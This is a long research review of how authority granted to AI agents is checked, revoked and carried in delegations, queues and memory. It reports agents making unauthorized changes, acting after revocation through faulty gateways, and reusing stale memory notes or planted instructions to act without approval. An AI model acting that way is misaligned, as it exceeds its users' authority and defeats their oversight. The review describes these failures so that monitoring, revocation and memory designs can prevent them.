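*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests more broadly whether agents overstep when no approval is withdrawn. Eleven models each did 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, for 2,211 runs. An agent might, for example, reply to a customer as asked but also comment on a linked internal ticket. Among runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% included a change the user hadn't authorized. That figure includes ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question and the scoring automatically counted the goal as met. On clear requests, the figure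 was 4.1%. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal about equally often (88.1% and 87.6%), but made unauthorized changes in 7.5% and 23.9% of their runs.

Success is sometimes better evidence that an agent followed the rules. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) reports that 95–99% of successful runs on a set of airline tasks broke no rule, because a forbidden change usually also left the database in the wrong final state. Even there, an undefended model broke a rule in 17 of 98 passing runs. A withdrawn approval is the worst case for scoring by final state, because the change that is now forbidden is the same one that is scored as correct.

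### Facts that the check leaves out

A check at the commit point enforces only the conditions someone has written down. Zheng and colleagues gave their PostgreSQL system precise conditions for 16 operations, such as "the snapshot has passed validation". The system made no unsafe writes in the situations those conditions covered. They then tested five hazards that the conditions omitted, including an expired approval and a file that another job had begun to use, and the system failed to block any of them.

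A cruder check, which refused any write if the record's version had changed, stopped three of the five. It also refused 80% of the harmless changes, while the precise conditions refused none. Even a note in an audit field would block an approved action. When Santos-Grueiro's policy tied approval to the whole ticket, a change to a field the agent never used likewise caused refusals for all five models. The choice is between listing the relevant facts, which risks an omission, and protecting the whole record, which interrupts safe work.

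Adding a missing condition may not be enough either. For the file that another job had begun to use, Zheng's team added a check for such jobs. The check caught jobs already on record but missed the new job in all 100 trials where one registered during the deletion. The problem disappeared only when the deletion and the new job had to take turns holding the same lock.

Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, tested several commit checks on 2,560 attack scenarios from the CONTINUITY project. Shu's own design let through 25% of the invalid effects, and a reimplementation of a design Shu calls "CommitGuard" let through 44.5%. CONTINUITY let through none, though its own team wrote the scenarios. Santos-Grueiro takes the reimplementation to be of his design, CommitGate, and objects that it uses a different policy and service, and that the scenarios test extra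 conditions, such as where data came from. The comparison is therefore a poor measure of CommitGate, but it supports Shu and Santos-Grueiro's shared view that a check can't protect a fact it doesn't include.

### Services without a usable commit point

The service also has to let the agent attach the check to the change. In the later paper *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro examined a tool that lets agents merge code on GitHub. GitHub's own interface can refuse a merge if the branch has changed since the review. The agent tool had no such option, so an agent using it could merge code nobody had reviewed, no matter how often it checked the branch beforehand.

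Santos-Grueiro argues that blocking future use of a permission doesn't stop work already started under it, and his experiment with Kafka, a system that passes messages between programs, supports this. He paused a request after Kafka had authorized it, removed the permission on every server in the test and then let the request continue, and it still wrote its message. His remedy was to delay confirming the removal until earlier requests had finished, so that "revoked" would mean that nothing more could arrive under the old permission.

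None of these checks undoes a change that has already taken effect. Santos-Grueiro does not count a later reversal as a cure, because the violation has already happened and, in many cases, people will have acted on it. For example, a customer may already have read a mistaken email. The checks also don't remove artefacts that an agent created with valid approval. If the user approves the nightly job on Wednesday and changes their mind on Thursday, a check at the commit point will stop the agent from creating another job but won't remove the existing one.

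## Proofs about withdrawing access that has spread

Suppose the user abandons the library update on Thursday morning and wants everything connected with it to stop. The agent's program exits, and the service hosting the project revokes the agent's token. The nightly job still starts at 2 a.m. on Friday because it has its own token. If the agent had asked another company's agent to rewrite the documentation, that work would continue on the other company's machines. An announcement already in a mail queue would still go out.

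Each of these leftovers is a carrier, a stored or running object that can preserve a permission, pass it on or use it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, a September 2026 preprint by Genliang Zhu and Chu Wang, counts delegated tasks, derived tokens, queued messages, timers and reservations among them. A carrier doesn't need the program that created it, so stopping an agent doesn't necessarily end its authority. An agent can also legitimately keep running after one of the people who authorized it withdraws, if somebody else authorized it too.

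The usual signs that a task has stopped each leave something out:

| What the user learns | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A service has acknowledged a request to cancel | The service received the request or tried to act on it | Work already under way finishes |
| The agent's program has exited | One program has stopped | Jobs, messages and other agents carry on |
| The issuer has revoked a token | Services that check with the issuer will refuse that token | Tokens derived from it still work, and so do requests that a service has already accepted |
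| One service has no pending work | That service is clear for now | A message arrives from another service |

The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, a standard that lets agents hand tasks to one another, treat cancellation as a request and don't guarantee that the work has stopped. Zhu and Wang consider this unavoidable, because remote work may already be past the point where anyone can stop it. They also cite measurements of agent software that kept running after a stop command.

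### Who loses access when one delegation ends

When access has spread, *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) uses a graph to work out who should lose it before it is withdrawn. Each point is an agent, and each arrow is a delegation from one agent to another. The arrows start from a root, a person or system that everyone involved trusts to give access. An agent has access if at least one unbroken chain of arrows leads to it from a root.

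Let G be the graph, reach(G) the set of agents that have access, and e the delegation that someone withdraws. The agents that should lose access are

reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

The backslash means "leaving out", so the formula gives all the agents that had access except those that would still have it without e.

Suppose a root authorizes a coding agent A and a release agent B. Both delegate to a testing agent C, which delegates to D, an agent that rents machines for the tests.

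| Delegation withdrawn | Agents that still have access | Agents that lose access |
|---|---|---|
| A → C | A, B, C, D | None |
| C → D | A, B, C | D |
| Root → A | B, C, D | A |
| A → C and B → C together | A, B | C, D |

In the first row, C keeps its access because B authorized it independently, and D keeps its access through C. An agent loses access exactly when every chain leading to it passes through the withdrawn delegation.

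A common simpler rule cuts off the agent at the end of the withdrawn arrow and everyone below it, so withdrawing A → C would wrongly cut off both C and D. Another rule follows the arrows only as far as one organization's records go. If B had never authorized C, and D belonged to another company, that rule would cut off C but miss D.

In the last row of the table, C and D lose access only when both A → C and B → C are withdrawn. Withdrawing either one alone removes nobody. A system that calculates each withdrawal separately from the original graph and then combines the results would therefore wrongly leave C and D with access. It has to remove both arrows before it calculates, or update the graph after each removal. Liu and colleagues tried 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawals in random graphs where many agents had several sources of access. Calculating the withdrawals separately left at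 least one agent with access it should have lost in about 21% of the sets.

They also ran their own workflows on LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. In all 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another source of access, the formula preserved the agent's access and the simpler cascade cut it off. Both results follow from the definitions. How often agents share a helper has to be observed, and the evidence on that is thinner. Of 47 workflow graphs extracted from 28 applications by other developers, 31 contained a step with more than one parent, so sharing seems common. But those graphs show the order of work and don't record anyone withdrawing access.

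A service at another company can't access the whole graph, so it has to rely on signed evidence. An issuer could leave out B → C to make C appear cut off. VERA therefore requires each agent's operator to sign a complete list of the delegations the agent has accepted, and the service rejects any proof that doesn't match the list. The prototype rejected all 40 forgeries of this kind.

The formula applies only where one surviving chain is enough to keep access. If a payment needs approval from both A and B, C should lose its access as soon as either withdraws, but the formula would let C keep it. The formula also covers only who may act from now on. If C has already queued a message on A's behalf, VERA does not address whether that message should be sent.

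### Narrowing access as it spreads

If each agent passes on less access than it has, there is less to withdraw. In *Bounded Agents*, by the independent researcher Xabier Muruaga, software outside the model calculates what a helper agent may do. The helper gets only the resources, actions and kinds of data that both its parent's permissions and its own role allow. It also inherits every ban on combining actions.

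Each resource has a damage score between 0 and 1, and the chain of agents has a limit on the total damage it may risk. If the limit is 0.8 and the chain has used 0.5, a new helper can reach only resources that score 0.3 or less. Muruaga proves that the set of resources within reach never grows from one delegation to the next. The proof requires each helper to inherit the amount its parent has used, since a helper that started from zero could reach more than its parent.

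This limits what an attacker gains by taking over a helper several steps down the chain, but it doesn't determine when the helper's access ends. Muruaga also assumes that an attacker can't act across sessions, so the guarantee wouldn't cover a planted instruction that stays in a scheduled job until the next night.

### A worker with two sources of authority

Zhu and Wang deal with work that agents have already started. In their counterexample, two sources of authority, which we can call teams A and B, support one remote worker. Under A's authority, an agent has reserved a machine at a cloud company and queued a message telling the worker to confirm the reservation. Team A then shuts its agent down. The cancellation succeeds, the issuer revokes the token and the program exits. But the message is still in the queue, so the worker can confirm the reservation and A will be billed for it.

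Shutting down the worker would prevent this but would also stop whatever it was doing for team B. If it were left alone, the worker could go on with A's reservation and use B's approval to justify it, which Zhu and Wang call laundering authority. Their protocol has to end everything that depends on A while preserving what B independently supports.

The goal, which they call root-scoped quiescence, is that one source of authority can no longer cause any new protected effect, such as a booking or a payment, at the services the protocol covers. Everything else may keep running.

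### Closing one source of authority

Each grant has a version number, and the protocol retires one version at a time.

1. A central ledger retires version 1 of team A's grant. In the same step it fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already in transit under that version.
2. The ledger now refuses to issue, pass on or widen any permission under version 1. Nobody gets access under version 2 without a separate approval.
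3. Each service installs a barrier that refuses later requests made under version 1.
4. Each service accounts for every carrier that depended on version 1.
5. A coordinator matches every message in transit with a record of what happened to it.
6. A separate verifier checks the reports and returns a verdict.

If the worker confirms the reservation after the version is retired but before the cloud company installs its barrier, the company may accept the booking, and the booking stands. The company then has to issue a receipt showing that it accepted this exact booking before its barrier. Once the barrier is in place, the company refuses the same request. The barrier does the same job as the commit-time checks that Santos-Grueiro tested, but for a whole version of a grant. Each service only has to order the events in its own records, so the companies don't need to compare clocks.

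A carrier passes the accounting if it has ended, if it can no longer cause an effect, or if its effect came before the barrier and has a receipt. It can also pass by moving to team B's authority, but only through a fresh decision that B's current grant is sufficient by itself. The move can't change the remaining operation or widen its effects, and it doesn't count until the system records it, even if B could have approved the work.

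The protocol also handles the joint approvals that VERA's formula leaves out. For each carrier, it records the smallest sets of grants that are enough. If a grant from either team A or team B is enough, the sets are {A} and {B}, and work can move from one to the other. If the work needs both grants, the only set is {A, B}, and retiring A's grant leaves it with no support.

Messages need separate accounting because accurate reports from services can still miss one. One service might report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a message, and another might report an empty incoming queue just before the message arrives. Both reports are true, but the message can still have an effect. The protocol gives each message a unique number and requires exactly one outcome for it: a listed carrier accepted it, a barrier refused it, or it expired under an enforced deadline. Counting messages wouldn't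 be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

### The three verdicts

| Verdict | When the verifier returns it | With the shared worker |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every listed service has a barrier, and every carrier and message has an acceptable outcome | The cloud company has refused the booking or has a receipt for it, and the message has a recorded outcome |
| Not quiescent | The evidence shows that something is still open | The worker can still confirm the reservation |
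| Indeterminate | Nobody has found anything open, but evidence is missing, outdated or contradictory | The cloud company doesn't reply |

A known problem takes priority over missing evidence, so the protocol returns "not quiescent" if any reservation is open, even if another service hasn't replied. The passage of time or the agent's report that it has stopped is never enough for the protocol to change "indeterminate" to "quiescent". A user would have to resolve the missing evidence or isolate the service that hasn't replied.

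### The theorems and their assumptions

Zhu and Wang prove nine results. Their main ones say, in plain words:

- If the verifier issues a certificate, no listed service will accept another protected effect under the retired version, and every relevant effect accepted before a barrier has a receipt.
- Work with sufficient support from another current grant can continue, and ending A's authority takes nothing away from B's.
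- The verdict doesn't depend on the order in which reports arrive, and neither a crash nor a repeated message can reopen something the protocol has closed.
- Reports from individual services don't prove that the whole task's authority has ended unless someone also accounts for the messages between them.
- If a service can neither list its remaining work nor install a barrier, no verifier can certify every case that deserves a certificate without also certifying some that don't.

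The last result has a short proof. Suppose two cloud companies look identical from outside, but one has nothing left to do for team A and the other holds a delayed request that will make a booking tomorrow. A verifier with the same evidence about both must give them the same verdict. If it issues a certificate, it is wrong about the second company, and if it never does, it fails to certify the first. The only safe verdict is "indeterminate", however sophisticated the verifier is.

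The safety results need nine assumptions. The most demanding are that every new permission goes through the ledger, that the list includes every service and message channel the old authority can reach, and that every carrier has a record of the authority it used. Each service also has to enforce its barrier correctly, and the records have to survive crashes. Because the proof assumes that the barriers work, it mainly shows that the old authority can't escape through gaps between the services.

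A further theorem establishes that a certificate will eventually arrive if, in addition to the earlier assumptions, services recover and supply their evidence, and messages either reach a destination or expire. If one company stays offline permanently, the protocol remains safe but may never finish.

### Tests without real services

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol with a ledger and a worker process on a local machine. The "effects" were harmless records, and names such as "remote task" were labels for kinds of service, with no actual services connected. All 17 cases produced the outcomes the researchers had specified beforehand.

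The most informative cases tested different ways to stop a scheduled effect. In both runs that used only cancellation, the worker acknowledged the request, but the effect went through afterwards. Retiring the grant's version without a barrier also failed to stop the effect in the one run that tried it. When a barrier was added to the retirement, the service refused the effect in both runs. It also refused the effect after a restart and when an old process tried to act on outdated records.

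The researchers wrote a separate program to check the logs. It agreed with all 17 outcomes and rejected all 44 logs the researchers had altered, even though they had recalculated the digital fingerprints to hide the changes.

This is good evidence that the program follows the protocol's rules in the cases tested. But the same two people wrote the protocol, the cases and the checker. The tests also involved no real queue, scheduler or cloud company, so they don't show whether such services can supply the barriers and receipts that the proofs assume.

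### When the notice arrives but access continues

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, October 2026) examines a system in which the barrier itself fails. It divides a withdrawal into six stages. A gateway here is a program that allows or refuses an agent's tool calls.

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the withdrawal |
| C1 | The sender has queued a notice |
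| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiver has stored it |
| C4 | Every listed gateway has started to refuse the old permission |
| C5 | No forbidden effect has occurred during a stated period |

Stages C0 to C3 can look identical whether or not the gateways ever receive notice of the withdrawal. A monitor that checks only those stages therefore can't determine whether a withdrawal worked without some further guarantee about the gateways.

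The researchers demonstrated this on 16 cloud machines with Keycloak, an open-source system for managing logins. Two receivers each passed withdrawal notices to four gateways. The researchers used a network rule to block one receiver from contacting its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every notice, but in each of 30 rounds its gateways allowed 112 of the 225 calls, and all 112 changed a file or a database. Another 30 rounds on a separate set of machines gave the same result. No calls got through without the rule or after it was removed.

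The 49.8% failure rate comes from the test's design, in which the researchers assigned exactly 112 calls to the blocked gateways, so it isn't an estimate of how often withdrawals fail in real systems. The test does show that a system can report successful delivery while half its gateways still accept the old permission.

In another experiment, an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, a 2025 model, could choose its next call after seeing each result. When the gateways enforced the withdrawal, the agent made 31 further calls over 20 runs, and the gateways refused all of them. With the fault, it made 344 further calls over 20 runs. All of them went through, and 145 changed something. The agent completed only 4 of the experiment's 60 tasks, so these figures are weak evidence of how a more capable agent would behave.

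Liu and colleagues built a monitor that reports completion only after C5. A gateway's late confirmation of the withdrawal doesn't erase a forbidden change the monitor has already detected. In eight constructed cases, treating C3 as completion gave seven false reports, treating C4 as completion gave five, and the full monitor gave none. Those cases came from the monitor's own test suite, so they are more useful for illustrating the difference than for measuring it.

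The monitor covers only the gateways, calls and period that someone listed in advance. Zhu and Wang's certificate also covers future requests, but that guarantee depends on barriers that the verifier has to trust. Watching for actual changes, as the monitor does, would be a sensible way to check whether those barriers hold.

### What one service has to show

A report that a service has finished is useful only if "finished" has a clear meaning. In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro says a grant has ended when nobody can start a new use of it and no earlier use can still cause a forbidden effect. Work that can't cause such an effect can continue. For example, a merge request that GitHub will accept only for the reviewed version of the code can keep running, because it can't merge anything else.

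His tests show how a report of an empty queue can miss active work. NATS, a system that passes messages between programs, can report no stored or pending messages while a program that has already received one is still about to act on it. Santos-Grueiro paused programs at that moment, and all 30 published their results after NATS had reported an empty queue. When the system also waited for such programs to finish, none published after the report. Similarly, Kubernetes saved all 30 requests that it had admitted before an administrator removed the permission, but saved none when it checked the permission again before saving. He arranged the timing to expose the gap, so these figures aren't failure rates either.

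Santos-Grueiro's analysis tool, EffectBound, returns "unsupported" instead of guessing when there isn't enough evidence about how a service behaves, but it can't detect a route that nobody has described. His first model of Kafka ended when every server had applied the withdrawal, so it left out the delayed write that his experiment exposed. A proof based on that model could have been logically valid and still given the wrong answer about Kafka.

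The merge check missing from GitHub's agent tool is one example of a control that agents can't reach. Santos-Grueiro also traced one safety control in each of 20 operations from the service's interface to the tool an agent would use. The programming libraries kept all 20 controls, but the agent tools kept only 11 intact. In the other nine operations, the agent tools omitted the control, weakened it or moved it to a different point in the decision.

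Zhu and Wang would use a report like Santos-Grueiro's as evidence from one service and combine it with evidence from the others. Moon Lee's *From Revocation to Closure*, a 2026 technical note from the RISU Institute, offers a way to check the collected evidence. As Zhu and Wang describe it, Lee's method compares the evidence with a stated definition of closure that covers an agent's authority, running work, commitments and operational state. The method doesn't shut anything down, so it would complement their protocol but couldn't replace it.

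### Carriers that nobody registered

If a listed service doesn't reply, the verifier returns "indeterminate", so the user knows there may be a problem. A service missing from the list is more dangerous. If nobody had listed the scheduler that runs the library update's nightly job, the verifier could return "quiescent" and the job would still start at two in the morning. The theorem would remain true, because it assumes a complete list, but the user would have the wrong answer. Keeping the list complete is hard with coding agents, because one that can run ordinary commands may be able to set up a job on a system its operator didn't think to list.

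Many existing services would also have difficulty qualifying. Zhu and Wang say that task cancellation, token revocation and queue receipts each supply only part of the evidence a certificate needs. A system built from those interfaces alone would therefore often have to return "indeterminate". This limits the protocol's immediate use, although an administrator could still use a list of what remains uncertain to decide where to look.

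An enforced expiry time can help with a service that offers no barrier. A user of such a service could give the agent a short-lived token and wait for it to expire, allowing for clock errors. The wait would be enough only if the service checked the token at the moment of each effect. If the service checked only when it accepted a job, the job could run long after the token expired.

Even a valid certificate doesn't undo an effect or erase what an agent has already read. If the cloud company accepted the booking before its barrier, team A still has to pay for the machine. Cancelling the booking is a new action that A's agent no longer has the authority to take, so someone has to approve a separate grant for the clean-up.

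## Studies of memory, files and skills kept between sessions

A protocol like Zhu and Wang's can end permissions that a system has recorded as such, but an agent may also keep a note that has the same effect and isn't in that record. Suppose the user from the library update revokes every token, then a month later starts the agent on a new task with a new token. The agent reads in its old memory note that the user lets it install packages without asking, and installs one. The new token allowed the installation, but because of the note, the agent skipped the confirmation it should have asked for first.

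Ding and colleagues call an agent "always-on" if state from earlier sessions affects what it does now, even if it runs only once a day. By that definition the library-update agent is always-on, as is any coding agent that remembers a project's conventions.

### How stored state acts as a permission

An agent can use a saved preference to fill in details that a request leaves out. If it has saved a colleague's address as the usual place to send test reports, it may send the next report there after the colleague has left the project. Nobody approved that delivery, because the agent never asked where to send the report.

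A saved skill is a procedure that an agent keeps after a successful task and can run again. It can preserve the user's decisions along with the steps. In the library update, the agent merged the branch because the user had accepted the change. If it saves the whole sequence as a skill and runs it on another project, it may merge code that nobody has accepted.

The model doesn't have to interpret a cached credential for it to work, since the service accepts it whatever the agent's reason for using it. Cached data raises a related problem because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, an agent may still hold a copy of a result after losing access to the source.

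The stored item may have been harmless and accurate when the agent saved it. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey based on 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) conclude that legitimate state can become unsafe when an agent reuses it for longer, more widely or with more authority than the original conditions justified. They therefore separate permission to store an item from permission to let it influence a later decision. An assistant may be allowed to keep a customer's email but not to follow an instruction in it. Zhou and Zhang make a similar distinction between evidence and authority. An agent can look up an approved recipient's address in a trusted directory, but it can't treat the directory as approval for another recipient.

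### Six questions about a stored item

Ding and colleagues propose six questions to ask about any item an agent keeps. The last column of the table gives the answers for the note about packages, assuming the user told the agent on Monday not to ask before installing packages for this update.

| Property | Question | The note about packages |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who or what permits the item to influence an action? | The user, in Monday's message |
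| Scope | Which users, tasks, tools and times does it cover? | This update only, although the agent left that out |
| Mutability | Can someone revise, replace, expire or lock it? | The user should be able to withdraw it at any time |
| Provenance | Which source, date and changes produced it? | The user's message, which the agent shortened |
| Recoverability | Can someone undo the decisions it led to? | Only if a log links installations to the note |
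| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment? | The agent uses it as a policy |

The answers affect one another, because an item that can trigger an action needs clearer authority than one that only supplies a fact, and its provenance may be the only evidence of that authority. Most memory systems explicitly store only an item's content, so a later session can't reliably answer most of these questions.

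The survey also sets out five invariants, conditions that should remain true whenever the agent writes, combines, uses or deletes stored items. Each has a simple violation in the library update:

- **Authority monotonicity.** An item may influence an action only under current authority, which can narrow but never silently widen. The agent breaks this condition if the user withdraws the exception on Wednesday and the agent relies on the note on Thursday.
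- **Scope non-expansion.** No change to an item may silently extend where it applies. The agent breaks this condition if it combines notes from two projects and applies one project's exception to both.
- **Deletion propagation.** Deleting an item must also remove its content from summaries, search indexes and other copies. A summary that still contains the exception after the user deletes the note breaks this condition.
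- **Provenance preservation.** A shortened item must keep enough of its history for someone to check and correct it. The agent breaks this condition if it keeps the exception but discards the record of whether it came from the user or a web page.
- **Rollback traceability.** Each action must have a link to the stored items that justified it. Without that link, a user who discovers that the note was wrong can't tell which packages the agent installed because of it.

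An agent that erases everything after each task meets all five conditions, but only because it has nothing to govern.

### What the count of 435 works can show

Ding and colleagues classified 435 works by which of the six properties and which stages of an item's life they addressed. The fewest works addressed authority (72, or 17%), compared with 160 for mutability and 153 for provenance. Among the stages, 269 works addressed retrieving stored items and 200 addressed writing them, compared with 66 for forgetting and 27 for rollback, which means reversing changes or decisions that a bad item caused.

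The survey team deliberately searched for work on permissions, deletion and recovery, so the gap isn't the result of searching only ordinary memory research. The sample could still have missed relevant work that uses different terms. The classifications were also imprecise. When a second person independently classified 236 of the works, the two sets of labels for the six properties agreed 74% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.44). Of the 19 works that at least one person marked for rollback, both marked only 11.

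Many such disagreements wouldn't erase the difference between 269 and 27, but another team might well get a number other than 72. The count is evidence of what researchers have focused on. It doesn't measure how many agents in use check the authority of their memories, or how well any of the 72 works handles the problem.

### Experiments with outdated entries and skills

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, tested what happens after someone deletes or corrects a source, or after a tool's interface changes. They used recorded histories from two benchmarks, one of tool calls and the other of long tasks spanning several sessions. For six existing memory systems, they measured how much of the affected material remained available and how many later actions used the outdated information.

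After a source changed, the six memory systems tested kept 70% to 94% of the affected items available, and 92% to 99.7% of later actions relied on outdated information. Leaving the memory unchanged scored 100% on both measures, so the test evidently counted only actions for which the outdated material mattered. The figures are therefore not general error rates for memory systems. None of the six had a feature for withdrawing everything derived from a changed source, and the result shows that ordinary updating and retrieval rarely do this by accident.

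One part of the study used a skill stored in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour. The table compares two kinds of repair. "Suppressed" is a percentage score for how well each repair stopped the skill from reproducing information that was meant to be forgotten.

| Repair | Later actions using outdated information | Suppressed by the skill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.7% |
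| Retrain the adapter only | 83.4% | 85.7% |
| Withdraw stored copies only | 0% | 12.5% |
| Both | 0% | 86.4% |

Retraining left outdated summaries and procedures in the store, and withdrawing them left the old behaviour in the weights. An agent that keeps skills in both places therefore needs both repairs, though even using both didn't suppress everything.

Ding and colleagues review other experiments with similar results. Jung and colleagues tested whether changes to one entry reached the entries that depended on it, and existing systems scored 3% on one task and 1% on another. Kwon found that an agent did worse with a memory that kept an outdated conclusion but lost its source than with an empty memory, because the agent became confident and nothing could correct it. Saving the source first fixed the problem.

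Shared memory can spread an error to agents that did not make it. In another experiment in the survey, agents reused records of earlier work that contained an evaluator's biased judgments. The bias affected later agents, and the researchers found no level of contamination low enough to be safe, even with an ideal process for condensing the records.

### Deleting a note and what came from it

Suppose that on Wednesday evening the agent condensed its notes into a project summary, which covers the new library's date format and the exception for installing packages. The agent's search index has one entry for each note and one for the summary. On Thursday morning the agent relies on the exception to install a package, and at noon the user deletes the note.

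If the memory system removes only the note, a search about installing packages can still return the summary. It may also return the original text if the index keeps its own copy. The user believes the exception is gone, but the next session still skips the confirmation.

A proper deletion has four steps:

1. **Find the item.** The system locates the note by its identifier, since several notes may have similar wording, and establishes whether the user wants to remove only this note or the exception wherever it appears.
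2. **Trace what came from it.** The system follows the provenance links to the index entry, the summary, the summary's own index entry and the installed package.
3. **Withdraw, then correct.** The system stops the agent from using any of the affected items before it starts to repair them. It then rebuilds whatever it can from sources that are still valid.
4. **Check that the influence has gone.** Someone searches for the exception in different words, then gives a fresh session a harmless job that involves installing a package, to see whether the agent asks.

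| Item | Made from | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Note about packages | The user's message | The system deletes it |
| The note's index entry | The note | The system deletes it |
| Summary | The notes about packages and dates | The system withdraws it and rebuilds it from the note about dates |
| The summary's index entry | The summary | The system withdraws it and rebuilds it after the summary |
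| Installed package | A decision based on the note | The user decides whether to keep it |

The order of the third step matters because repairs take time. When Zhao and colleagues left affected items in service during repairs, the work took about half as long, but every outdated item stayed available until the repairs were finished.

*MemTX* (2026) describes a similar repair that varies by type of item. The system revokes beliefs and quarantines summaries, profiles, index entries and shared copies until it can rebuild them. If the agent has already acted on a bad belief, for example by issuing a refund, the system logs a duty to reverse the action or records that it can't be reversed, but doesn't carry out the reversal itself. It gives each tool a fixed label as reversible or irreversible, so it can't represent a refund that becomes irreversible once the bank settles it.

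### Choosing what to rebuild

Rebuilding everything can cost more than it is worth. Zhao and colleagues assign each item i a value wᵢ and a repair cost cᵢ, and choose the set of repairs that maximises

Σ (wᵢ − λcᵢ)xᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the system repairs the item and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets the weight given to cost. If the system repairs an item, it must also repair every withdrawn item needed to rebuild that one.

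Suppose λ is 1, the summary has a value of 1 and a cost of 4, and its index entry has a value of 5 and a cost of 1. The summary alone scores −3, so it would not be worth rebuilding. The index entry scores 4 but can't be rebuilt without the summary. Together they score 1, so the system rebuilds both.

With complete provenance, the researchers' system left no outdated item available on either benchmark. This result is guaranteed by design, because the system withdraws everything the provenance links lead to. The experiment measured how much useful memory the system could restore. Of the items it didn't remove outright, it restored between 5% and 22% after a deletion and between 33% and 45% after a correction, depending on the benchmark. This was more than 90% of what attempting every repair restored, at 57% to 76% of the cost. But most of the affected memory was lost, especially after deletions,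 because the source needed to rebuild it was gone.

The replacements also need testing. Checking only their format had a false-pass rate of 88.6%, and checking only task performance had a rate of 29.8%. The full set of checks let no outdated replacement through in the experiment, but Zhao and colleagues caution that a replacement could still be wrong in situations the checks don't cover.

### Missing links and incomplete checks

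The method depends heavily on its provenance records. When the researchers removed 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed available, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did.

The effect is so large because one missing link makes everything beyond it untraceable. For comparison, if each link in a single chain of 19 has a 1% chance of being lost, the chance that the item at the end becomes untraceable is 1 − 0.99¹⁹, or about 17%. Even a record that is 99% complete isn't good enough for deletion in a memory where items build on one another for months.

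If the agent in the library update had not recorded that it used the note when it wrote the summary, the trace would miss both the summary and its index entry. A text search might find the summary, but not if the agent had rephrased the exception as "no need to check before adding dependencies". *MemTX* has the same limitation and never repairs an item whose origin nobody recorded.

Chen and colleagues observe that an attacker needs only one working route, while a successful repair must cover every place where the item could become active again. They found little evidence in the research on whether repairs reach derived items or hold up once an agent starts learning again. In one experiment cited by Ding and colleagues, supposedly forgotten information resurfaced when a question used another name for it or required several steps of reasoning.

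A log that nobody can alter helps to trace a bad memory, but if the log contains the memory's text, the memory cannot be fully deleted. A system can reduce this conflict by keeping identifiers and links in the log and storing the content elsewhere, although laws on keeping and erasing records may limit that choice.

### Rolling back stored state

Restoring an earlier copy of the whole memory avoids tracing individual items. If the agent restored the copy from before Monday's session, it would lose the note about packages and everything derived from it, but also the useful note about dates. The old copy might contain permissions the user had since withdrawn, so the system would have to reapply every later deletion and withdrawal.

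Restoring an agent's memory to an earlier state doesn't undo what the agent has done since. An agent that no longer remembers sending an announcement may send it again. Research on a system called ACR-Fence, described by Ding and colleagues, found that agents write slightly different requests after a restoration, so a service may treat a repeated payment as a new one. The remedy is to keep a separate record of irreversible actions and return the recorded result instead of repeating the action.

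The survey's 27 works on rollback cover three different abilities: restoring stored information, reversing a partly completed task, and undoing an effect outside the system. The last is the hardest and, according to the survey, rarer than the total suggests.

### AOEP-v0, a test of how agents manage state

Most memory tests check whether an agent remembers the right answer. Ding and colleagues built a pilot called AOEP-v0 (Always-On Evaluation Protocol) to test whether an agent also keeps track of deletions, permissions and conflicts.

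The test feeds a memory system a series of events one at a time. In one series, a user saves a billing value, a restart repeats the write, a collaborator proposes a different value, and the owner then asks for deletion. Each event includes details such as its source, how far to trust that source, what the event replaces, and a permission epoch. The permission epoch is a counter that goes up whenever someone's authority changes. The system then answers neutral questions, and an ordinary program, rather than a language model, checks the answers.

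One score measures whether the system performs its required duties, such as recording a deletion or blocking an action whose permission has lapsed. A second measures whether it avoids leaking forbidden information. A combined score would be too high for a system that remembers nothing, since that system would pass every leak check.

The team ran seven systems through nine situations. Five of them used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to read the stored material.

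| System | Duties performed | Leak checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program that applies the protocol's rules | 15 of 15 | 41 of 41 |
| No memory | 0 of 15 | 41 of 41 |
| Stored text, most recent entries first | 7 of 15 | 40 of 41 |
| Stored text, all of it in view | 7 of 15 | 40 of 41 |
| Stored text, found by similarity search | 7 of 15 | 40 of 41 |
| Imitation of Mem0, which extracts short facts | 4 of 15 | 38 of 41 |
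| Mem0 itself, in a local setup | 3 of 15 | 36 of 41 |

The three text stores could usually show that a value had been deleted, but they failed to report the current permission epoch, block outdated permissions, flag conflicts or log a rollback. They failed even with all the text in view, so poor retrieval wasn't the cause. Mem0, a widely available memory package, did worse because extracting facts discarded details that the text stores had kept by accident. In two situations it returned an address it should have withheld, first a deleted billing address and then one from an untrusted source.

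Changing the model made little difference. When shown everything, four models of up to 8 billion parameters performed between 4 and 7 of the 15 duties. In three longer situations based on realistic tasks, the reference program performed all 9 duties, the text stores performed 4, and the imitation of Mem0 performed 2. The text stores also let an attacker's instruction to redirect a payment or refund affect the agent's actions.

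The comparison is less independent than it appears in the table, because the same team wrote the rules, the situations and the reference program. That program's perfect score shows only that the duties are achievable. The other systems had nowhere to store a permission epoch or a rollback log, which made some failures almost inevitable. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the decisive experiment, which they haven't run, would be to add those fields to a fact-extracting store and repeat the test. They also used small models, so their results don't show how the strongest current models would perform.

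### When an agent's work has no end

Ending permissions when a task ends works only if the task does end. An assistant that watches an inbox or looks after a household's calendar may run for years. Its task permission would stay open all that time, and a preference from the first week could still authorise an action in the third year.

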